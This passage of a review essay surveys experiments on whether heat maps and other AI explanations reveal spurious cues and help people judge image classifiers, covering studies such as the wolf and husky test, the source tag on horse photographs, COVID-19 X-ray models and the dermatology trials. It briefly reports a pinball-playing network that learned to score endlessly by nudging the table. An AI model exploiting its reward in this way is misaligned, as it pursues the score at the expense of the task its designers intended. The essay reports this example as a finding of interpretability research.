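Colin and colleagues then compared utility with a faithfulness score from the deletion test, which hides the most highlighted pixels first. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. On the two tasks where heat maps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. Differences in faithfulness did not explain the failure on foxes either.

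They considered two other explanations. One is that a faithful heat map may be too complicated to take in. They estimated each heat map's complexity from how far a standard image format could compress it. The simplest heat maps were the most useful for huskies and wolves, but this did not hold clearly for leaves, and the heat maps of foxes were no more complex than the others.

The other explanation is that heat maps do not show which property of a highlighted region mattered. This fits the results of the fox task better. Colin and colleagues used software to estimate how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes would look to a person, and found that heat maps were less useful when those parts looked more alike. If the ears of two foxes look nearly the same, knowing that the ears mattered doesn't help anyone guess the answer. But this pattern depends heavily on the contrast between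 the fox task and the other two tasks, which differ from it in many other ways.

Colin and colleagues' results give only mixed support to their conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none, which they base on a control group that saw heat maps unrelated to the network. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of heat-map experiments, repeats the conclusion. In the last round of Colin and colleagues' experiment, people who had studied the unrelated maps were right 48.5 per cent of the time on foxes, compared with 58.8 per cent for people who had seen no maps. On huskies and wolves the difference was only 1.5 points, and on leaves those who had studied the unrelated maps did 1.6 points better.

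*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, predictions and computed scores in one study. In it, 166 graduates in information or communication technology each saw heat maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants looked at three photographs with heat maps, estimated how often the network classified that kind of object correctly, and predicted whether it would be right about six more photographs.

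The three ways of evaluating the methods gave different results. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between methods. People predicted the network's performance best with Grad-CAM, but not by much. Their estimates of its accuracy were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. They were wrong about 37 per cent of the individual photographs with Grad-CAM, compared with about 39 per cent with Guided Backpropagation and 40 per cent with LIME, and only the difference from LIME was significant. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven computed scores, including two of the three meant to measure faithfulness, and Grad-CAM did best on the third, insertion.

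Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network, so its win on deletion may reflect how the deletion test works more than how faithful the maps are. Kares and colleagues did find links between some scores and people's estimates of the network's accuracy, but they say these links often ran in a counterintuitive direction.

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate faithfulness

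The comparisons show that a heat map can score well on a standard test of faithfulness without being useful, but they cannot show that faithfulness is unimportant, because changing the method changes other features of the heat map too. If people find Grad-CAM's soft blobs easier to read than the fine edges of Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM may help them more even when its maps are less faithful.

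The same problem could produce the negative relationship that Colin and colleagues observed. Detailed heat maps might tend to get better deletion scores but be harder to understand. The more faithful methods would then be less useful on average, even if greater faithfulness always helped at a given level of detail.

Baer and colleagues add that real methods often differ only slightly in faithfulness scores, perhaps too little to affect people. In their own experiment, they varied faithfulness much more and did find an effect. The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible. A large loss of faithfulness can make an explanation useless, but among commonly used methods, the explanation's format and the task may matter more than the faithfulness score.

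### Explanations that contain errors

Some experiments compare correct explanations with plainly incorrect ones. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people identify birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation was either a sentence or three similar photographs. Each person saw 12 birds, three for each combination of a right or wrong AI answer and a correct or incorrect explanation.

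An explanation counted as incorrect if it did not fit the species the AI had named. One sentence about a Cerulean Warbler, for example, mentioned a grey head, which that species does not have. The researchers selected these errors from the output of real explanation software rather than inventing them.

Whether an explanation is correct in this sense is separate from whether it is faithful. A sentence that matches the field guide may have nothing to do with how the network identified the bird. In another case, the AI misidentified a photographed Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler, and the three similar photographs all showed Tennessee Warblers. Morrison and colleagues counted this explanation as incorrect because the photographs did not match the answer. But the software had chosen them by comparing the network's internal features, so they may have accurately shown which images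 were similar according to those features. They could also have warned someone who knows birds that the answer was wrong.

According to Baer and colleagues' summary, incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying the birds, especially non-experts. This makes sense, since only someone who knows the bird can notice that the grey head is a mistake. *Imperfections of XAI*, by Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, likewise reports that imperfect explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well they did with it. That study had the same number of participants, 136, and mostly the same researchers, so it may not be independent evidence.

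*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) tested people who looked for faults with the help of an AI, sometimes with a heat map highlighting the suspected fault. Most highlights were accurate, but some were in the wrong place, and the AI sometimes missed faults or reported ones that did not exist. Highlighting did not improve performance overall, because its effect depended strongly on whether the AI and the highlight were accurate.

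All of these experiments measured how well people did the task with the AI, not how well they understood the AI. An incorrect explanation could lower performance by making people distrust a right answer, even if it taught them nothing false about the model. The results therefore support checking explanations for errors, but they are only indirect evidence about whether more faithful explanations improve understanding.

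Incorrect explanations can also harm people's performance after they stop using the AI. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison, 2025), people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI that explained its answers in text. According to Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations worsened the joint performance of people and AI, and people also did worse when they later classified buildings on their own. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect and report that it damaged people's procedural knowledge, which is their understanding of how to do the task.

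The participants had apparently treated explanations of the AI's answers as lessons about architecture. A faithful explanation could mislead them in the same way if the AI relied on a spurious cue. Baer and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the AI and of its explanations separately, to test whether people notice that such a cue is spurious or learn to use it themselves.

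## Whether explanations reveal spurious cues

A model that relies on a spurious cue can score well on every test set that contains the cue, so accuracy alone will not reveal the problem. A faithful explanation should help by showing that the model uses something unrelated to the task. Several well-known studies report finding spurious cues this way. In some of them, however, the investigators knew or suspected what was wrong before they looked at any explanations, and later experiments suggest that such prior knowledge or suspicion matters a great deal.

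### Huskies, wolves and newsgroup posts

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies to see whether people could detect its flaw. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

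Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Participants said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each participant had mentioned snow or the background.

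| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half of the students had thought of the snow without any explanation, though all of them had other theories too. The study had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, but it is unlikely to explain why almost everyone named the right cue. Every participant judged the bad classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have lowered trust in a good one. The conditions were favourable, since the students knew what a spurious correlation was, the researchers asked them directly how the classifier worked, and snow is easy to see and name.

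Ribeiro and colleagues also used a dataset with a flaw that nobody had planted. It contains public posts from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism, which a classifier can often tell apart by message headers and authors' names. One such classifier correctly labelled 94.0 per cent of the held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent of web pages on the same two subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of these words, scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Choosing by accuracy on the posts would therefore have favoured the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

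Mechanical Turk workers who were not machine learning experts compared explanations of the two classifiers side by side and were good at identifying the better one. In another experiment, workers saw explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it should not use. These words were deleted and the classifier was retrained, in three rounds that each took a worker less than four minutes. The classifier then did much better on the web pages, which the workers did not know existed.

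The workers had no list of spurious words, so the explanations did reveal cues they hadn't known beforehand. But their instructions were to look for faults, and each cue was a word they could read. They needed no expertise to see that an author's name is a poor reason to classify a post as atheist, but a highlighted patch of an X-ray is much harder to judge.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

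Researchers often call a model that relies on unintended cues a Clever Hans predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions. He could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a model that relied on a spurious cue to recognise horses. They compared a neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were accurate on horses. The neural network's LRP heat map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named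 the source of the photograph.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive of that category. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident that the photograph showed a horse, but hardly affected the neural network. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its classification from "car" to "horse".

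Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report suspecting the tag beforehand. The contrast between the two maps led them to examine the photographs more closely. The heat map gave them a hypothesis, which they confirmed with edited photographs. Their conclusion therefore does not depend on LRP being faithful in general, which matters because some versions of LRP failed Sixt and colleagues' tests.

They also examined heat maps for a network that played a computer version of pinball. After long training, the maps no longer highlighted the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they were surprised to find that the network was scoring endlessly by nudging the table, which the software allowed far more than a real machine would.

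### Comparing many heat maps at once

Inspecting heat maps one at a time is slow, and a person may not notice a pattern that is spread over many of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heat maps into groups. It has four steps:

1. The software computes an LRP map for every image of interest, such as all the photographs of horses.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size, which makes them faster to compare.
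3. It applies spectral clustering, which links each map to the maps most like it and looks for groups with many links inside them and few links to the rest.
4. It examines the eigenvalues, a list of numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next indicates well-separated groups, and a person then looks at those groups.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse photographs formed four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding in another. In the other two groups, they highlighted tags, on upright photographs in one and on wide photographs in the other.

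The team already knew about the tag, so this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known cue. The aeroplane result is better evidence, because SpRAy found a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand. The neural network accepted only square images, so software had padded the borders of the photographs. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. SpRAy flagged the aeroplane maps because they fell into very distinct groups, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

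This is probably the clearest case here of explanations revealing a cue that no one was looking for. A coloured strip along the border of a heat map looks like noise until it appears on many maps of aeroplanes. However, the method groups maps largely by where the colour falls, so it may miss a cue that appears in different places in different images or affects the whole image. A person also has to recognise that a group is suspicious.

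### COVID-19 models

During the first year of the pandemic, many researchers published models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, some scientists already wondered whether these models were using arrows and other irrelevant marks. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated this by training networks the same way as the published ones.

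DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to expect a problem. Their training data combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly. When they tested their networks on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the original X-rays.

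The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the new data. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. This left spurious cues as the best explanation, and they used heat maps to identify them.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, which alone would have been reassuring. Many others highlighted the markers for left and right (like the metal tokens in the pneumonia example), arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. DeGrave and Janizek were medical students as well as computer scientists, and knew that radiologists do not routinely use the diaphragm to look for COVID-19. A layperson would not know that highlighting there was suspicious.

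DeGrave and colleagues also made counterfactual images. They trained image generators to make X-rays from COVID-19 patients look like those from other patients, and vice versa. The generators changed the brightness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite category, so they must have relied on some of these changes.

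Finally, the researchers tested individual cues. Swapping the markers that label left and right between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the classifiers' outputs significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image made the classifiers more likely to predict COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the two sources of X-rays.

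The maps therefore helped identify particular cues in networks that already looked faulty. DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanations are needed even when a model does well at a new hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of data, so a classifier could use either as a cue and still pass a test on outside data. This is a strong argument for looking beyond accuracy, though the experiments with edited images support it as much as the heat maps do.

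### Planting a cue

In each of these studies, experts chose the images, read the explanations and checked their suspicions. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would also help an engineer who receives a finished model and doesn't know which cue to look for. They planted cues in the training data so they would know what a correct explanation should show.

Each network sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified ten breeds of dog. The researchers added a cue to the images in a single category, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The cue was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

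Training on altered images does not guarantee that a network uses the cue, so Adebayo and colleagues defined a spurious score to check. For a cue c that goes with category j,

score = P[f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j],

where f(x) is the network's answer to an image x without the cue, and x + c is the same image with the cue added. Suppose a network puts 200 untagged hand X-rays into other age groups. If 180 of them move to the pre-puberty group when the tag is added, the score is 180/200 = 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and category.

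They then compared heat maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests. As a rough guide, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | The two maps compared | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The spurious network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | The method shows the cue |
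| Unknown cue | Maps from the spurious and normal networks of an image without the cue | The method gives no warning |
| False alarm | Maps from the spurious and normal networks of an image with the cue | The method may make a normal network look spurious |
| False alarm against the ideal map | The normal network's map of an image with the cue, and the ideal map | The method marks a cue that the network ignores |

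These are the results for the tag:

| Task and method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hands, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hands, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hands, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
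| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

When an image contained the tag, the spurious network's maps usually showed it, but the normal network's maps often did too. For dogs, the normal network's plain gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than the spurious network's did (0.71). An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot conclude that the network relies on it.

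Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the unknown-cue measure that people get no warning from the maps when the image lacks the tag. The high similarity between the two networks' maps for Guided Backpropagation supports this. For the other three methods, the similarity was about 0.4 or lower, which is close to weak by the researchers' own guide, so the maps did differ. That difference may still be useless in practice, because an engineer has only one network and no normal version to compare it with. Two normal networks trained from different random starting points could also produce somewhat different maps.

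The blurred background was much harder to detect. On hand X-rays, the known-cue measure fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps failed even when the researchers knew what to look for.

### Concepts and training examples

TCAV had similar limits. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked images for six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag or the stripes as another concept, TCAV detected the network's reliance on it, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it did poorly with the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, the scores for spurious and normal networks were not significantly different, so those results would not prompt an engineer to test for a tag.

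Influence functions can even make a network that relies on a spurious cue look better. If the test image has a tag, the most influential training images tend to have tags too, and since only one category has tags, they tend to belong to that category. A reader who doesn't notice the tags might conclude that the network has learned the category well.

Heat maps and influential examples can therefore reveal a source tag only if someone chooses the right input. For a heat map, they must choose an image that contains the tag and request the explanation for the category associated with it. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, so ten random horse photographs would include at least one tag about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one photograph in a hundred had a tag, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

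### What users did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then had 200 people assess networks that classified dog breeds, after warning only one of two randomly chosen groups about possible spurious cues. The participants included 30 machine learning researchers and 21 practitioners. Of the rest, 50 knew the subject well, 47 had limited familiarity with it and 52 had none. Participants saw the network's answers with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

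These are median ratings. An asterisk marks what the researchers report as a statistically significant difference in mean rating from the group that saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
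| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues describe the explanations as ineffective against unknown cues because participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the networks that relied on spurious cues, whichever explanation they saw. A median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a hospital from adopting a faulty model. Even with the warning, only TCAV lowered the median to 2.

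"Ineffective" is too strong a word for these results. Without a warning, every explanation significantly lowered the median rating of the spurious network, from 4 to 3. Influential examples also lowered the rating of the normal network, so they may just have made people more cautious. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network's rating stayed at 4, which suggests that people could tell the two networks apart to some extent. Even a one-point drop could be useful if it leads someone to investigate further.

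However, the ratings do not show whether anyone identified the cue, as most of the students did in the husky study. One-point differences between medians are also weak evidence. People who received the warning but no explanation gave the spurious network a median rating of 4 and the normal one a 3, although the spurious network should have scored lower. It is more accurate to call the explanations unreliable, because they sometimes made people doubt a faulty network, but when people had no doubts, that was little assurance that the network was sound.

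### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than these results suggest. They objected that the values of Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between different kinds of explanation. To demonstrate the problem, they generated heat maps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heat maps.

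Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. It receives an explanation and predicts whether the network behind it is spurious or clean. If the classifier is good enough, its average error (in bits) is approximately

error ≈ 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious networks and those of clean networks. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The classifiers were often not good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used their accuracy as the score instead. An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

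For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each type, and the researchers tested it on the remaining 30 of each. They used two collections of images, dSprites and 3dshapes. These are the classifier's accuracies when the cue was a small square in the corner:

| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other categories without the cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other categories without the cue |
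|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients maps | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Influential examples | 88.7% | 86.0% | 67.5% | 61.5% |
| Concepts | 71.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 56.2% |

The most surprising results are for images of other categories without the cue. If the square went with circles in training, for example, these would be images of other shapes with no square. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the heat maps for these images, yet on 3dshapes the classifier identified every spurious network. Learning the cue for one category had apparently changed how the network processed other categories too.

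This shows that the explanations contain information, but not that people can use it. Cardozo and colleagues did not test human readers, so their claim that people often cannot see the information rests on their own inspection of the maps. The claim fits the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which a second network could use Grad-CAM maps to predict failures but the maps did not help people.

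It is also debatable whether the cue was really unknown. The classifier had no description of the cue, but it was trained on 140 networks labelled as spurious or clean, all with the same cue. An engineer with one finished network has no such collection. To build one, she would have to choose a cue to plant, and Cardozo and colleagues do not show that a classifier trained on one cue can detect another. Even if the classifier correctly labelled her network as spurious, she would not learn from the label what the cue was.

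### Clinicians and systematically biased models

A trial with clinicians avoided some of these difficulties by making the irrelevant evidence easy to notice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case.

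Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions. For three of these six, the model was systematically biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density when the model was biased.

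| Condition | Accuracy compared with no AI | 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points | 4.9 to 13.2 |

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but it is more precise to say that the trial found no clear benefit. The interval includes a benefit of 7.2 points, which would offset more than half of the original loss but still leave a substantial one. When the model was not biased, the clinicians did slightly better than they had without AI, so merely having a model's predictions did not confuse them.

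In an interview in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said that the maps were meant to be obvious, with the model completely focused on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the condition. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. The biased models mainly reduced specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it, and the explanations did little to restore specificity.

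One likely reason is that the clinicians were not looking for this kind of fault. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7 per cent of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased based on patients' demographics. To find the fault from the heat map, a clinician also had to notice that the model was using bone, realise that low bone density indicates old age, and suspect that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. Each clinician saw only three patients with a biased model, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern.

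The students in the husky study had an easier task because the researchers asked them how the classifier worked, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose patients and could ignore the heat maps. The trial used a web survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients, or have less time to study the maps. It still shows that experts in a subject may fail to act on irrelevant evidence in an explanation, even when the researchers consider it obvious.

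### Checking the data for unsuspected cues

If people cannot reliably notice a cue in individual explanations, software can do more of the searching. One approach divides images into segments and groups similar segments from many images into possible concepts, which TCAV can then test, so users should not have to think of each concept themselves. But when Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25 per cent of the examples they tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

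Another approach examines the training data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a "detective" can separate COVID-19 cases from others better than chance, that property is a possible spurious cue in the data. The method found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

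These properties affect the whole image, so heat maps would be poor at showing them, as LIME is with a sepia tint. Each detective covers only one property, and somebody must think of that property first. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* takes a broader approach. Its software, AutoQC, computes statistics for large collections of X-rays and selects some images for people to review before anyone trains a model.

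Finding a possible cue in the data does not prove that a model uses it. A developer can check whether it does with the spurious score, which does not require explaining any single decision.

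## How explanations change whether people follow the model

Developers can check a model for spurious cues before releasing it, but users still have to decide whether to follow each answer. Experiments on these decisions usually report accuracy, the share of cases people get right with the model's help. Accuracy can rise because people follow the model more often when it is right, or because they catch more of its mistakes. An explanation may help with one and harm the other, and readers can't tell this from overall accuracy alone.

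### The two parts of accuracy

Let a be the share of cases the model gets right, and g the share of those right answers that people agree with. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of the model's wrong answers on which people nevertheless decide correctly. Then

joint accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × r.

In an invented example, a model classifies 100 moles as cancerous or harmless and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, its users agree with 85 per cent of its right answers and correct 50 per cent of its wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78. With explanations, they agree with 95 per cent of its right answers but correct 30 per cent of its wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82.

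| What users did, out of 100 moles | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 68 | 76 |
| Rejected a right answer | 12 | 4 |
| Caught a wrong answer | 10 | 6 |
| Followed a wrong answer | 10 | 14 |

Users classify four more moles correctly, but they also follow 14 wrong answers instead of 10. Following a wrong answer is called overreliance. Whether the higher accuracy is worth the added overreliance depends on how harmful each mistake is. If users follow the model in calling four more cancers harmless, a clinic might prefer the lower accuracy.

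The gain also depends on how often the model is right. If explanations had the same effect on people's behaviour but the model was right only 60 per cent of the time, their accuracy would fall from 71 to 69 per cent. The effects cancel out when the model is right two thirds of the time, because agreement with its right answers rises by 10 points while recovery from its wrong ones falls by 20. An explanation that raised accuracy at the hospital where researchers tested it could therefore lower accuracy at another where the model does worse, unless people there noticed the model's mistakes and became more careful.

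A person may agree with the model only because she would have given the same answer without it. Some experiments therefore also record what people decide without help and measure how much their accuracy changes.

### Early experiments

Some early evidence comes from models much simpler than neural networks. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results.

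Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so only the way the model was presented could explain differences between the groups. The numbers described the model exactly, so poor results could not be due to unfaithful explanations.

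The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practised on 10 apartments and then assessed 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the sale price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. Because price estimates aren't simply right or wrong, the researchers measured how far participants' estimates were from the model's predictions. Deviating from the model was usually a mistake for ordinary apartments but a good idea for the two unusual ones.

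Participants who saw the numbers behind the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it significantly more closely on the ordinary apartments, even though it was more accurate than they were. On the unusual apartments, participants who saw the model's numbers corrected its mistakes less than those who saw only its predictions. Being able to predict a model's output is therefore not enough to make people rely on it appropriately.

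The results were much the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people busy with the model's numbers overlooked the odd layouts. The fourth experiment supports this: when a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the difference in how well people corrected the model's errors almost disappeared. In an unplanned analysis, they also found that people who saw all eight features with their numbers, the most information of any group, did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices.

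Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) put a more ambitious question in the title of their paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They were interested in complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either could alone. According to the formula, people with a model's help beat the model only if

(1 − a) × r > a × (1 − g),

which means that they catch more wrong answers than they reject right ones. In the example of the moles, users with explanations meet this condition (6 against 4) and users without explanations do not (10 against 12). People can therefore start to outperform a model while catching fewer of its mistakes. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled two studies by Bansal and colleagues with 14 others and found no detectable benefit from adding explanations to an AI's predictions.

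### Lay people diagnosing moles

Later experiments separated cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026, but the figures here are from the preprint. They match the main results Xu gave in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI.

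Each lay participant saw 12 photographs of skin and judged whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, and half were of dark skin. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right about exactly ten of the 12, close to its usual accuracy. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

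- the network's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation
- the same with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the same with similar images that had the predicted diagnosis
- the same with a written explanation

GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, wrote the explanations. It was separate from the network that made the diagnosis, so its text gave a possible reason for the prediction rather than a record of how the network reached it. The similar images all had the label the network predicted, so they also supported the prediction whether or not it was correct.

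Participants judged each photograph with and without the AI's help, which raised their average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

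The displays rank in the same order in every column. Those that helped more when the AI was right did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people follow the AI more often. An explanation that helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones would have helped more when the AI was right without doing more harm when it was wrong.

Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, overall accuracy still rose by 2.9 points. If the AI had been right only half the time and the effects had stayed the same, the explanations would have lowered accuracy by almost a point. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says of the AI's help in general that wrong predictions hurt people more than right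 ones helped, and that people improved overall because the team had been able to train a very good model (interview with Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. The extra harm from text when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because each person saw only two wrong predictions. The adjusted estimate is 4.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

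The AI's help mostly reduced false alarms and hardly helped people find more melanomas. It raised accuracy on ordinary moles by about 11 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas and the overall gain was about 6 points, accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point.

### Why the written explanations were persuasive

Three dermatologists rated how accurate and how informative each explanation was, given the photograph. When the AI was right, even poorly rated text helped people more than poorly rated heat maps or similar images did. This suggests that people were responding to the form of the explanation as much as to its content. (The ratings do not measure faithfulness to the network.)

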